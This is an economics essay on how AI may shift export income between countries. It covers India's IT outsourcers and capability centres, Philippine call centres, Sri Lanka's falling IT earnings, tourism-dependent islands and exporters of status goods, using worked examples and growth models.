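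A share sell-off in February 2026 cut the market value of Indian IT companies by about $44 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. By mid-September, the Nifty IT index of Indian technology shares was down about 21% for the year. TCS announced some 12,200 job cuts in 2025. The largest IT companies together added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of 2025-26, according to the Dutch bank ING, which Huxiu cites. The whole industry added about 135,000 jobs over the full year, so nearly all the new jobs must have been at other companies.

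Many of them were probably in global capability centres, the offices that multinationals run in India to do their own software, finance and research work. India had about 2,117 of these centres in 2025-26, with 2.36 million staff and revenue of around $100 billion. When an American bank moves work from Infosys to its own new centre in Bengaluru, Infosys loses the contract but the work remains an Indian export.

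Business Standard gives the centres as one possible explanation, citing a single market analyst, but other evidence supports it. Foreign companies usually set up their Indian subsidiaries as private limited companies, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. The RBI's 2018 article linked these companies' rising share of software exports to foreign firms' subsidiaries. That share was 35% in 2012-13, 49% in 2016-17 and 61% in 2025-26. In 2024-25 private limited companies' exports grew by 11.6%, while those of public limited companies, which include the big listed outsourcers, grew by 1.3%. The gap narrowed in 2025-26, when the growth rates were roughly 9% and 6%. Private limited companies also include many Indian-owned firms, so these figures don't measure the centres alone.

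The timing suggests that AI didn't start the shift. The ten companies' sales equaled 71.9% of India's software exports in 2017-18 and 45.8% in 2025-26, and the decline began more than four years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. These ratios aren't true shares, because the companies' sales include work by their foreign offices. The foreign-currency revenue of the Indian parent companies alone was 33% of exports in 2025-26, the lowest in at least 21 years.

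Smaller Indian firms have also taken business from the largest ones. Between April and June 2026, TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by about 1% to 3%, while Persistent grew by 16% and Coforge by about a third. Persistent and Coforge sell AI systems to the same kinds of client as the larger firms, but have fewer existing contracts that those systems could undercut. AI may therefore be helping some Indian exporters at the expense of others, which would affect share prices more than India's income.

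### What a company centre changes for India

Company centres make export revenue a poor guide to the market price of software. A centre sells only to its parent company, which usually pays its running costs plus a small margin. Its recorded exports therefore depend on how many people it employs and what they earn, and hardly respond to the market price.

Suppose an American bank pays an Indian outsourcer $100 for a piece of work. The outsourcer spends $60 on wages and $20 on offices and other local costs, and keeps $20 as profit. The bank then opens its own centre, which hires the same people for $66 and spends the same $20 on local costs. The bank pays the centre its $86 of costs plus a 10% margin, or $94.60.

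| | Outsourcer does the work | Bank's own centre does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Indian exports | $100 | $94.60 |
| Revenue of Indian outsourcers | $100 | $0 |
| Wages in India | $60 | $66 |
| Other local costs | $20 | $20 |
| Profit or tax that stays in India | $20 | about $2 |
| Domestic income | $100 | about $88 |

Exports fall by only 5%, even though the outsourcer loses the whole contract. The last two rows assume that Indians own the outsourcer and that the government takes a quarter of the centre's $8.60 profit. India keeps about $88 of the original $100, and its workers are better off.

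Suppose AI doubles what the staff can do. If the bank keeps everyone and gives them twice as much work, exports stay at $94.60 and the price of each piece of work halves. The bank gets the entire saving, unless the staff can win higher pay. If the bank has no extra work for them, it can halve the staff, and Indian exports fall by almost half. A growing centre is therefore evidence that the parent still wants Indian staff, but not that India is keeping any of the gain from AI.

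Company centres may also grow more slowly. The *Nasscom-Zinnov GCC Landscape Report 2026* describes these centres redeploying staff instead of recruiting. If parent companies meet new demand by retraining existing staff, the centres could expand what they do for years without adding much to Indian exports or jobs.

### The Philippines has more to lose from routine work

India's results are weak evidence about the Philippines, because India does relatively little call-centre work. In the RBI's survey, customer interaction services fell from 10.9% of IT-enabled exports (BPO and engineering) in 2012-13 to 5.0% in 2016-17, well before generative AI. In the Philippines, contact centres make up most of the industry.

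Outsourcing revenue equalled 8.2% of Philippine GDP in 2024, according to AMRO, while the industry employed 3.8% of workers. These figures imply that the average worker in the country produced a little under $10,000 of GDP, about half the revenue a contact-centre worker brought in. If a quarter of contact-centre staff, about 400,000 people, had to move to average jobs, the country would lose roughly $4 billion a year, or nearly 0.9% of GDP. The loss could be smaller, since some of the revenue pays for foreign software and foreign owners' profits, or larger if many of these people found only below-average jobs or none.

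That is about three times the largest direct loss of Philippine income that would result if digital services became 10% cheaper. For the Philippines, the number of people contact centres employ therefore matters more than the price per call.

These figures are from 2024, so they don't capture any effect AI agents have had since. In September 2026, the ING economist Deepali Bhargava called fears of AI disruption premature in both India and the Philippines, and said the outsourcing industry was adapting. However, the supporting figures in Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026) are Indian. ING also sees growth moving away from customer support, data entry and document checking, which is bad news for the Philippines because it specialises in customer support.

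AMRO argues that machines can't easily replace work that needs empathy or cultural understanding, and that Filipino professionals could do more data analysis and health-care work. People may well keep handling calls about a bereavement or a disputed hospital bill, but a centre that keeps only the difficult calls needs fewer staff unless it wins many new clients. Outsourcing other than contact centres employed only about 200,000 people in the Philippines in 2024, so it would have to triple in size to replace 400,000 lost jobs.

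### Sri Lanka's fall

Sri Lanka's export earnings from computer, IT and BPO services fell by 15.5% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka's IT and BPO Sector Faces Sharp 15.5% Drop* (2026). The article cites "official data" without naming an agency. The likely source is the Central Bank of Sri Lanka, which compiles the country's balance of payments.

Four weeks earlier, the same outlet's *Sri Lanka's ICT and BPM Export Revenue Falls 10.5%* (Lanka Newspapers, 2026) had reported a fall of 10.5%, while the country's wider services sector grew. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the earlier figure covered January to August and earnings were normally even across the year, September's earnings must have been less than half those of the previous September to bring the nine-month fall to 15.5%. More likely, the two reports use different periods or definitions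 of the industry. Both show a fall of more than a tenth, so it is more certain that earnings fell than by how much.

Lanka Newspapers reports that nobody has fully explained the fall. The analysts it cites suggest weaker demand from the United States and Europe, difficulty keeping skilled staff, and poor infrastructure. It doesn't mention AI as a cause. Weaker American demand is hard to reconcile with the 11% rise in Indian software sales to the United States in 2025-26. The two periods overlap by only three months, so demand could have weakened later. If it didn't, Sri Lanka seems to have lost business that its competitors kept.

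AI could have contributed to that. If Indian firms adopted AI faster and cut their prices, they could have taken clients from Sri Lankan firms, which would be an example of the competitiveness effect that the OECD model predicts for slow adopters. Losing skilled staff would produce the same export figures. When a programmer emigrates, Sri Lanka loses the exports that person produced, even if the price of software hasn't changed. The average income of people who stay may hardly fall, and the programmer may send money home. Total earnings can't separate these explanations without figures on the number of clients, the size of the workforce and the price of renewed contracts.

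The fall is probably large enough to matter for Sri Lanka's current account, which covers trade, investment income and money that emigrants send home. The account was in deficit by $420 million over the same nine months, according to Daily FT's *Current account dips back into deficit in Sept* (2026). If the industry normally earned $1 billion a year, a 15.5% fall over nine months would cost about $116 million, more than a quarter of that deficit.

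### What is known about prices

None of these records measures the price of a finished piece of work, so the table shows, for different prices, how much the amount of work would have had to change to produce the reported revenue.

| Reported revenue | Price unchanged | Price down 10% | Price down 20% | Price down 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT services: +12% | +12% | +24% | +40% | +60% |
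| India, BPO: +0.4% | 0% | +12% | +25% | +43% |
| Sri Lanka, IT and BPO: −15.5% | −16% | −6% | +6% | +21% |

Sri Lankan firms may therefore have done a sixth less work at the old price, or a fifth more work at a price 30% lower. Indian BPO firms may have done the same amount of work as the year before, or much more work at a much lower price.

Employment figures make the largest price falls in IT services unlikely. Nasscom puts workforce growth in the Indian industry at 2.3%. If staff numbers in IT services grew at that rate, a 30% price fall would mean each worker produced 56% more in a single year. That matches the largest gain on a single coding task in the experiments behind the OECD model, and a whole industry is unlikely to have reached it. A 10% fall would mean each worker produced about 22% more, which is easier to believe.

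Across the whole industry, total revenue rose by 6.1% on Nasscom's figures, and revenue per worker rose by about 3.7%. The average price of the work therefore fell only if output per worker grew by more than 3.7%. The year before, revenue grew by 5.9% and the workforce by 2.3%, so revenue per worker rose by about the same amount. AI tools improved greatly between the two years, with no visible effect on this growth rate. However, a shift towards better-paid engineering work could have offset lower prices for routine coding, and the figures include hardware and sales within India.

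Huxiu reports that clients are pressing Indian outsourcers for lower prices and shorter contracts, and that some are using AI to bring work back in-house. Such reports show which way prices are moving but not by how much. The best-documented change is in what clients pay for. Payment now depends on results in about 80% of TCS's contracts for business services such as finance and human resources, double the proportion before generative AI spread. Wipro reported that its internal use of AI had freed up capacity equivalent to 20,000 employees.

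Payment by results changes who gets the saving from AI and when. Suppose a client pays $10 million a year for the work of 200 people, and AI lets 160 people do it. If the contract bills for people, revenue falls to $8 million straight away at the same rate per person. If the contract fixes a price for the result, revenue stays at $10 million and the outsourcer keeps the saving until renewal, when the client will ask for a share. A three-year contract from early 2025 would hold the old price until early 2028. India's revenue in 2025-26 may therefore partly reflect prices that clients agreed before AI agents could do much of the work.

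**Freelance platforms.** Clients on freelance websites buy one job at a time, so prices there can change within weeks. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, one of the largest such sites, before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT could partly do, such as copy-editing, with freelancers in less affected occupations. Relative to the less affected group, the more affected freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. Their pay per job therefore fell by roughly 3%, either because rates fell or because the jobs became smaller.

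Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a larger effect on demand on another big platform, where new job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to jobs that depended more on manual skills. Both comparisons would overstate the loss if clients spent the money they saved on other kinds of freelancer.

These studies come closer than trade data to isolating AI's effect, but they cover small jobs for individual clients and the much weaker models of 2022 and 2023. Neither study measures a country's income. Earnings and the number of jobs fell together, which makes it less safe to assume that lower prices will bring in enough new work to compensate.

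### Other causes of the changes

Exchange rates affect all of these figures. India's clients pay for 72.6% of its software exports in dollars, and the average dollar bought about 4% more rupees in 2025-26 than the year before. In rupees, the ten big outsourcers' revenue therefore rose by 8%, compared with 3.6% in dollars, and even BPO exports rose by about 5%. An Indian firm could have cut its dollar prices by about 4% and still earned the same number of rupees for each job. Some of the discounts clients are winning may therefore come from the weaker rupee rather than AI.

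Weak demand could also explain the outsourcers' slow growth. Deccan Chronicle lists it alongside AI as one of two pressures on the industry in February 2026, when several large companies were expecting better sales in the coming year. The four largest grew by only 1% to 3% in the quarter after the financial year ended. A client that delays a software project because of high interest rates and one that gives the project to an AI agent look the same in an outsourcer's accounts at first, but the client that delayed is likely to come back.

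American tariffs apply to goods, so they don't directly raise the price of Indian software, but they can reduce the IT budgets of retailers and manufacturers that import goods. Visa rules could explain the small fall in earnings from staff who work at clients' offices. Free Press Journal's *US Accounts For Over Half Of India's Software Exports In FY26* notes that the RBI's data don't establish a link with either policy.

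India's monthly export figures are too erratic to show whether AI is having an effect. Total services exports, which include transport and travel as well as software, grew 7.2% year on year in September 2026, after growing 13.7% in August (webindia123, *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September*, 2026).

India's long-run record is more informative. Software exports rose from 3.3% of GDP before the pandemic to about 5.2% in 2026, according to ING, and exports of business services more than doubled as a share of GDP, to 3.3%. Since 2022, India's digitally delivered exports have grown by 45%, compared with 32% worldwide. Most of that growth came from the expansion of the world market, but India's share of the market also rose by about a tenth. This fits the OECD model's prediction that a seller with high AI adoption takes sales from its rivals, although the growth of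 company centres would have raised India's share even without AI.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that India as a whole has become poorer from selling these services. It also doesn't show how much richer India would have been without AI, or how much of the new revenue stays in the country. If exporters spent 2% of their revenue on foreign AI systems, for example, they would pay about $4.4 billion a year, more than a quarter of the growth in software exports in 2025-26.

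## Why tourism exporters might gain

India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka export work that AI can increasingly do, whereas a hotel stay in the Maldives still takes cooks, cleaners and boat crews. Tourism counts as an export because foreigners pay for it, even though they consume it in the seller's country. If AI makes software and accounting cheaper while hotel prices stay the same, the money from each guest buys more imported software and accounting. The country's terms of trade improve without any change in its hotels.

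Lanza and Pigliaru (1999), in *Why Are Tourism Countries Small and Fast-Growing?*, worked out when this effect is strong enough for a tourism country's economy to grow faster than that of a partner with faster productivity growth. The partner in their model makes manufactured goods, but the same math applies if it sells software.

### How a slow industry can keep up

Suppose one country produces only manufactured goods and another produces only holidays. Workers learn by doing, so output grows 5% a year in manufacturing and 1% in tourism. Buyers everywhere have the same tastes, with a constant elasticity of substitution, s, between holidays and goods. If holidays become 1% more expensive relative to goods, people buy s% more goods per holiday.

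The supply of goods grows 4% a year faster than the supply of holidays. People will only buy them in those proportions if the relative price of holidays rises by 4% divided by s each year:

growth in tourism's relative price = (growth in manufacturing − growth in tourism) ÷ s

The tourism country's income, measured in manufactured goods, grows by this amount plus the 1% growth in its own output.

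| Elasticity of substitution (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in tourism's relative price | 8% | 4% | 2.7% | 2% |
| Growth in the tourism country's income | 9% | 5% | 3.7% | 3% |
| Growth in the partner's income | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The tourism country therefore outgrows its partner only if s is below 1, that is, if people are reluctant to give up holidays as holiday prices rise.

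Real income grows a little more slowly than this, because people also buy holidays. If everyone spends a tenth of their money on them, and s is 0.5, real income grows by 8.2% a year in the tourism country and 4.2% in its partner, so the gap is still four points. Growth can't continue at that rate forever, because holidays take up more and more of the world's spending. Once their share passed about 62%, the partner's real income would fall as its productivity rose, as in Bhagwati's immiserizing growth. Starting from 5%, the share would take about 90 years to reach that level.

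Whether a tourism country outgrows its partner may not be the right test of whether it gains from AI. Suppose AI raises the partner's growth from 2% to 5% a year. The tourism country's growth then rises from 3% to 9% if s is 0.5, and from 1.5% to 3% if s is 2. In the second case, the tourism country falls further behind its partner every year but still gets richer faster than it would have without AI.

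The model also explains why the countries that specialise in tourism are usually small. Each tourism worker needs a certain amount of coast or other natural attraction, so a country with few beaches per person can put only some of its workers into tourism. Holidays there become ever more expensive, and its residents go abroad instead. In Lanza and Pigliaru's account, specialisation depends on the amount of coast per worker, and small islands happen to have a lot of it.

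### When holidays are a luxury

So far, rich and poor people facing the same prices have spent the same share of their income on holidays. *Tourism Specialisation and Economic Growth* (Lanza, 1998) adds a fixed amount of manufactured goods that people must buy before they spend anything on holidays. They then split the rest of their income between manufactured goods and holidays, with s equal to 1.

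Suppose these necessities take up a fifth of all goods. When the output of goods grows by 5%, the amount left after necessities grows by 6.25%. The relative price of holidays then rises by 5.25% a year instead of 4%, and the tourism country's income grows by 6.25%, faster than its partner's even though s isn't below 1. The advantage fades as people get richer. After about 14 years, the output of goods has doubled, necessities take up only a tenth of it, and the tourism country's growth has slowed to about 5.6%.

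Álvarez-Albelo and Hernández-Martín (2007), in *Explaining High Economic Growth in Small Tourism Countries*, find a similar pattern in a model where the small country has no productivity growth. It sells holidays to a rich country and buys machines with the money. If holidays are a luxury, a 1% rise in the rich country's income initially raises its tourism spending by about 3%, and the small country grows much faster than the rich one for a long time. If they aren't, tourism spending initially rises by only 1.3%, and the small country's lead in growth is smaller. In both cases, income per person in the two countries ends up growing at the same rate, 2.13% a year, because holidays become 1.27% more expensive each year relative to machines.

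### What happened to tourism countries after 1980

*How Fast are Small Tourism Countries Growing?* (Brau, Lanza and Pigliaru, 2007) compared growth in 143 countries between 1980 and 2003. Fourteen of them had fewer than a million people and earned more than 10% of GDP from foreign tourists. Real GDP per person in these countries grew by 2.23% a year, against 1.91% in the OECD countries, 1.20% in other small countries and 1.00% across the whole sample. At those rates, GDP per person rose by about 66% over the 23 years in the tourism countries and by about 26% across the whole sample. After allowing for income in 1980 and openness to trade, countries whose tourism receipts were 10 percentage points of GDP higher grew half a percentage point faster a year.

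Fourteen countries is a small group, and they may have done well for reasons unrelated to tourism. For example, Brau and colleagues had no education data for the full sample. Brau, Di Liberto and Pigliaru (2010) later warned in *Tourism and Development* that the earlier results might be biased because the analysis had left out the quality of government. They used 1980–2007 data, added measures of corruption, the rule of law and political stability, and still found that tourism was associated with faster growth in almost every version of the test.

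Chen and Ioannides (2020), in *International Tourism and Short-Run Growth*, followed 157 countries from 1995 to 2017 and found that specialising more in tourism had no significant effect on growth across all countries and a small positive one in the OECD. In the OECD, a 10% rise in tourism's share of exports, such as from 10% to 11%, was associated with about 0.1 percentage points more growth a year. Tracking each country over time is a tougher test than comparing one country with another, because a country's lasting advantages can't affect the result. The finding is discouraging for small islands, since most OECD countries depend little on tourism.

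None of these studies separates higher prices from more visitors, and Brau, Lanza and Pigliaru acknowledge this about their own study. Their optimistic explanation is that holidays may have become more valuable, as in the model, a trend that could continue. Their pessimistic explanation is that the countries may have been filling up their coasts with hotels, which has to stop eventually.

Two things favour the pessimistic explanation. First, real GDP largely leaves out gains from better export prices, so its fast growth suggests that visitor numbers rose, although higher prices can also raise real GDP indirectly by paying for new machines and buildings. Second, the timing fits. For the 12 tourism countries with data back to 1960, the 2010 paper finds that growth was slightly below the OECD's in the 1960s, 2.5 times the OECD's in the 1970s, and only slightly above it in the next two decades.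 That looks more like a one-off boom as cheap flights and package tours reached new beaches than a steady rise in holiday prices.

### Do people give up holidays when prices rise?

The optimistic explanation holds only if s is below 1. The main support for this comes from Lanza's estimates for 13 European countries between 1975 and 1992, which range from 0.13 in Austria to 0.97 in Germany.

These figures seem to contain a sign error. In the same set of estimates, a 1% rise in the price of foreign travel cuts the amount people buy by between 1.03% and 1.82%. Foreign travel took only a few per cent of household spending, so a higher price made people very little poorer, and nearly all of that response must have been switching to other things. That implies an s of 1 or more. Lanza's formula uses the effect of other goods' prices on travel's share of spending, but the published values can be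 reproduced only by using the effect of travel's own price, which in a two-good model has the same size and the opposite sign. With the sign corrected, the 13 estimates run from 1.03 to 1.87.

Lanza, Temple and Urga (2003) also studied 13 OECD economies in *The implications of tourism specialisation in the long run*. Brau and colleagues cite it as evidence that s is low, but it has the same problem if it uses the same calculation.

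Other estimates also suggest a price elasticity somewhat above 1. Álvarez-Albelo and Hernández-Martín cite 1.24 for spending on travel abroad, from a 2004 study by Egon Smeral. No single number is very reliable, though. Peng, Song and colleagues (2015), in *A meta-analysis of international tourism demand elasticities*, reviewed 195 studies and found that the results depend on the origin, destination, period and statistical method.

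The evidence that holidays are a luxury is stronger. Lanza cites 777 earlier estimates of income elasticity that average about 1.8, and his own estimates are above 1 in all 13 countries. So tourism exporters will probably gain as their customers get richer, but not grow faster than them for long.

A rough calculation shows how large the gain from AI might be. Suppose AI makes tourists' home countries 5% richer over ten years, which is near the middle of the OECD model's range. With an income elasticity of 1.8, people there would want to spend 9% more on foreign travel. Take a destination that earns 30% of its GDP from tourists. If it and its rivals keep visitor numbers the same, prices have to rise by about 7% to offset the extra demand (9% divided by a price elasticity of 1.24), and the destination gains about 2.2% of GDP. If they all build enough hotels for 9% more visitors at the old price,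 its exports grow by 2.7% of GDP, but most of that pays for staff and materials that could have produced something else, so the country gains much less unless the new staff would otherwise have been unemployed.

### Which economies depend on tourism

Álvarez-Albelo and Hernández-Martín use World Bank data to list 25 economies where receipts from foreign tourists exceeded 10% of GDP in 1998. The table shows some of them, with averages for 1980–2004 from Brau and colleagues' 2010 paper.

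| Economy | Population in 1998 | Tourism receipts, % of GDP, 1998 | Average, 1980–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | 261,000 | 56 | 43 |
| Palau | 18,000 | 49 | 48 |
| Aruba | 68,000 | 47 | 43 |
| St Lucia | 152,000 | 46 | 39 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 70,000 | 41 | 39 |
| Macao | 425,000 | 41 | 45 |
| Bahamas | 294,000 | 33 | 40 |
| Seychelles | 79,000 | 31 | 25 |
| Jamaica | 2.5 million | 18 | 16 |
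| Jordan | 4.6 million | 14 | 10 |
| Dominican Republic | 8.1 million | 14 | 10 |

These figures are more than 20 years old, and the shares will have changed, partly because of the pandemic. The list has probably changed less, since small islands have few other things they can export.

The 25 economies together had about 23 million people, a small fraction of the population of the Philippines. Higher holiday prices could matter a great deal to the Maldives, but the countries that depend most on tourism are far too small for their gains to offset what large sellers of knowledge services might lose.

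### If the tourists lose their jobs

In the models above, all buyers in a country are alike, so it doesn't matter who receives the extra income, but it matters a lot if AI reduces travellers' incomes. Many foreign tourists are office workers from rich countries, and the official definition of a visitor also includes business travellers, whose trips depend on office jobs too.

Suppose 1,000 households of office workers earn $100,000 each and spend $4,000 a year on foreign holidays. AI cuts the income of 200 of them by 40%. If their holiday spending has an income elasticity of 1.8, it falls by about 60%, which cuts the whole group's holiday spending by $480,000, or 12%.

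The $8 million that these households used to earn now goes to someone else. If it goes to the shareholders of AI companies or of the firms that cut the jobs, tourism exporters break even only if the shareholders spend at least 6% of it ($480,000) on foreign travel. The office households spent 4% of their income that way, and rich people usually save more of any extra money. The shareholders may also choose private villas over beach hotels, which would help some destinations and hurt others.

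AI also creates income. If the economy's total gain were $16 million instead of $8 million, the shareholders would need to spend only 3% of it on travel. The 800 households that kept their jobs would also have more to spend on holidays, because software and accounting would cost them less. Tourism exporters therefore do better if the gains from AI are shared widely in the countries their visitors come from. The OECD's estimates of income gains assume full employment, which is the favourable case.

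### New destinations and crowded beaches

High prices attract competitors. In the example with s at 0.5, the tourism country's income grew by 9% a year because the world's supply of holidays grew by only 1%. If new resorts elsewhere raised that growth rate to 4%, the price would rise by 2% a year instead of 8%, and the original country's income would grow by only 3%. Lanza mentions new destinations and countries that switch from manufacturing to tourism as reasons for caution. AI could create more such competitors, because a country that loses call-centre work may well try to attract more tourists.

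Existing destinations have some protection from competition because, according to Álvarez-Albelo and Hernández-Martín, tourists like variety and see each island as a different product. But a family that would never give up its summer holiday for a new television may readily choose Mauritius over the Seychelles, so a single island has much less control over its price than the industry as a whole.

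Crowding limits how many visitors a place can take. Cerina (2006), in *Tourism Specialization and Sustainability*, models a small economy whose visitors dislike crowds and care about the environment, so each new arrival makes the place less attractive to the others. A limit can still increase the seller's income by raising prices. If tourism output doesn't grow at all in the earlier example, income grows by 10% a year instead of 9% when s is 0.5, but by 2.5% instead of 3% when s is 2. Since s is probably above 1, a cap that applied everywhere would likely reduce the industry's revenue slightly, though it would also reduce staff costs and protect the beaches. Marsiglio (2018) argues that we can't know in advance whether tourism-led growth will last, because specialising in tourism also changes the rest of the economy.

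AI might also ease the limit on tourism supply. If robots or better software raised productivity growth in tourism from 1% to 3% in every destination, the tourism country's growth would fall from 9% to 7% with s at 0.5, but rise from 3% to 4% with s at 2.

### Who gets the higher price

Critics of mass tourism say that most of the money it brings in leaves the destination. *The Contribution of Tourism in National Economies* (2023), a study of Greece, attributes this "leak" to large companies that buy imported goods instead of local ones.

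Suppose a couple from Munich pays $3,000 for a week on an island. A German airline takes $1,000, which doesn't count as the island's export. The hotel gets the other $2,000 and spends $600 on imported food, drink and equipment, $800 on wages and local suppliers, and $200 on fees to an international hotel chain. The remaining $400 is profit, which the island taxes at 20%. If the owner is foreign, the island keeps the $800 and $80 in tax, or $880 of the $3,000.

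The island keeps even less of a price rise. If the hotel can charge 10% more, it earns an extra $200. Wages and the cost of supplies don't change at first, so the whole $200 is profit and the island keeps only the $40 it collects in tax. By this arithmetic, the 2.2% of GDP in the earlier calculation would shrink to less than 0.5%. In the model, workers receive everything their industry earns, so it leaves this effect out.

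Residents gain more from tourism if they own the hotels or the land under them, or if hotels have to raise wages to compete for staff. Both are more likely where land and workers are scarce, as they are on many small islands.

### What a boom does to other industries

When hotels pay more, workers leave farms and factories, and rents rise for everyone. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble Dutch manufacturers had when natural gas exports rose sharply. A 2005 study cited by Álvarez-Albelo and Hernández-Martín found signs of it in Spain's island regions, where industry declined as tourism grew rapidly.

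In a 1991 model by Brian Copeland, growth in foreign tourism makes the host country richer by raising the price of its local services, even if its factory sector shrinks. Workers move to hotels because hotels pay better, and the country can import the goods it used to make. But the gains are uneven: a teacher who rents a flat near the beach, for example, pays more and earns nothing extra.

Over a longer period, the loss of industry may matter more. In Lanza and Pigliaru's model, workers learn faster in factories than in hotels, so a country that gives up its factories loses that faster learning. Higher holiday prices more than make up for this loss if s is below 1, but only partly if s is between 1 and 2, unless tourism firms can learn from the faster-learning industry, a possibility that Lanza also considers.

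A country that exports little besides tourism is also exposed to sudden drops in travel. The pandemic stopped most international tourism within weeks in 2020, and countries such as the Maldives had no other large export to fall back on. Falling office employment in Europe or America would reduce bookings more slowly, but the decline could last much longer.

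## Why exporters of status goods might gain

Many factories can make a watch that keeps better time than a Rolex for a hundredth of the price. Switzerland still exported 25.6 billion francs' worth of watches in 2025, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025*. That is about 3% of the country's GDP. Expensive watches are status goods, which people value partly because few can have them, or because of who made them and where. If AI makes ordinary goods and services cheaper, the relative price of these watches should rise, as with holidays in places like the Maldives, and each watch exported would then pay for more imports.

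### Why a perfect copy is worth less

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon costing $10 to $20 with a machine-made aluminium one costing 10 to 20 cents. Both work equally well, but the silver spoon also displays its owner's wealth. Veblen called spending for this purpose conspicuous consumption. He reckoned that the silver spoon would lose 80% or 90% of its value to its owner if it turned out to be a machine-made imitation, even if only an expert could tell the difference. Better copying technology doesn't prevent this loss, because people want the spoon partly for what it cost.

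Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) explains why economic growth makes status goods more expensive. Growth can give every family a washing machine, but not the house with the best view. Hirsch called goods like that house positional goods. Once families have washing machines, they use the rest of their money to bid against each other for the house.

Scarcity, place of origin and human craftsmanship can all make a status good valuable, but they don't protect an exporting country equally well. Scarcity alone doesn't tie income to any one country, because a company anywhere can make 500 of something and stop. Place of origin protects a country better. EU law reserves the name Champagne for wine from one French region, and a company can label a watch "Swiss made" only if at least 60% of its production costs arise in Switzerland. Craftsmanship is easier for other countries to match,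 since embroiderers in India also work by hand and usually earn less than those in France. Many of the most expensive goods combine all three, such as a watch that a few craftspeople in Geneva finish by hand.

### How the price rises with buyers' income

Suppose buyers spend a constant share of their income on a good whose supply can't grow. Then:

price = (share of income spent on the good × buyers' total income) ÷ quantity

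If buyers' income rises by 20% and they spend a constant share of it on the good, the price also rises by 20%. If the share instead rises from 1% to 1.1%, the price rises by 32%, since 1.2 × 1.1 is 1.32. The constant-share case is the tourism formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1.

Most luxury brands can produce more if they want to. Suppose an Italian brand sells 10,000 handbags a year for $5,000 each, and each bag costs $1,000 in wages and leather. Its customers then become 20% richer and spend 20% more on its bags.

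| | Before | Same number of bags | 20% more bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags sold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Price | $5,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Export revenue | $50m | $60m | $60m |
| Cost of making them | $10m | $10m | $12m |
| Profit before tax | $40m | $50m | $48m |

Only a higher price improves Italy's terms of trade, but the brand gains almost as much from selling more bags as from raising the price, because each bag sells for five times what it costs to make. A bookkeeping firm in Manila that competes on price charges little more than its costs, so extra orders would add almost nothing to its profit. The brand's markup therefore matters more here than the limit on supply.

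When the brand raises its prices, customers switch to others or stop buying. If they always spent a fixed sum on it instead, the brand would earn most by making one bag and charging $60 million for it. Citing the consultancy Bain & Company, Barry (2026) reports in *Luxury consumers seen nudging sector back to growth despite global tensions* that buyers rebelled against steep price rises. Prices have since stabilised, and brands have added cheaper products.

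### Will richer people buy more from other people?

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that when AI makes everything else cheaper, people will have money left over and will spend a larger share of their income in the "relational sector". This sector consists of goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. It includes handmade clothes and live music, but also teaching, nursing and hospitality.

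The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheaper and Americans ate more of it, but they spent a smaller share of their income on it. People may have moved their spending because food's price fell relative to other prices (a price effect), or because they became richer and wanted other things (an income effect). Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) found that income effects explain more than 75% of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services.

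This matters to Imas because an income effect doesn't require human work to stay expensive. Even if AI cut costs equally in every sector, people would still spend a growing share of their income on the things they want more of as they get richer. But the finding covers very broad sectors, and "services" includes software and accounting as well as nursing. It shows that richer people buy more services, and machines might provide those services in future.

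Imas's experiments with Kristóf Madarász test the desire for exclusivity more directly. When some participants learned that a random group of people would be unable to get a product, the amount they were willing to pay for it roughly doubled. They were anonymous, so they couldn't show off, and the exclusion was random, so they couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from it. They seem to have liked having something that others couldn't have.

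In a second experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. A human-made print was worth 44% more as a single copy than as one of many, while an AI-made print was worth 21% more. Imas later told Patel that the larger edition had 500 copies and that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. The two accounts differ on the AI prints, but in both, being unique adds more to the value of a human-made print.

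A fashion house that let AI design its bags might therefore lose part of the premium it earns from exclusivity. But the argument about growth depends on richer people paying a larger premium, which the experiments don't show. Imas relies on household surveys for that. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education.

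But little of this spending crosses a border. If an American family saves money on software and accounting and spends it on a tutor and a restaurant, no exporter gains. A country such as the Philippines could benefit if its nurses moved abroad and sent money home, but that depends on other countries' immigration rules. Imas applies the argument mainly to rich countries and finds the outlook more worrying for poorer ones, which built their economies on making commodities for the rich.

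### New goods compete for the same money

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that people will keep spending a large share of their income on human-made things. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell starts with an example that favours Imas. A person's satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only up to 1, so the preference for human work is weak. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. If the quantity of human-made goods stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value one more unit, human-made goods account for about 12% of spending when there are 2 machine-made goods, 52% when there are 5 and 99% when there are 10.

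Trammell objects that the limit of 10 won't stay fixed, because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on singers. But people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending is still close to zero. If inventions raise the limit as fast as production grows, human-made goods' share of spending falls towards zero too.

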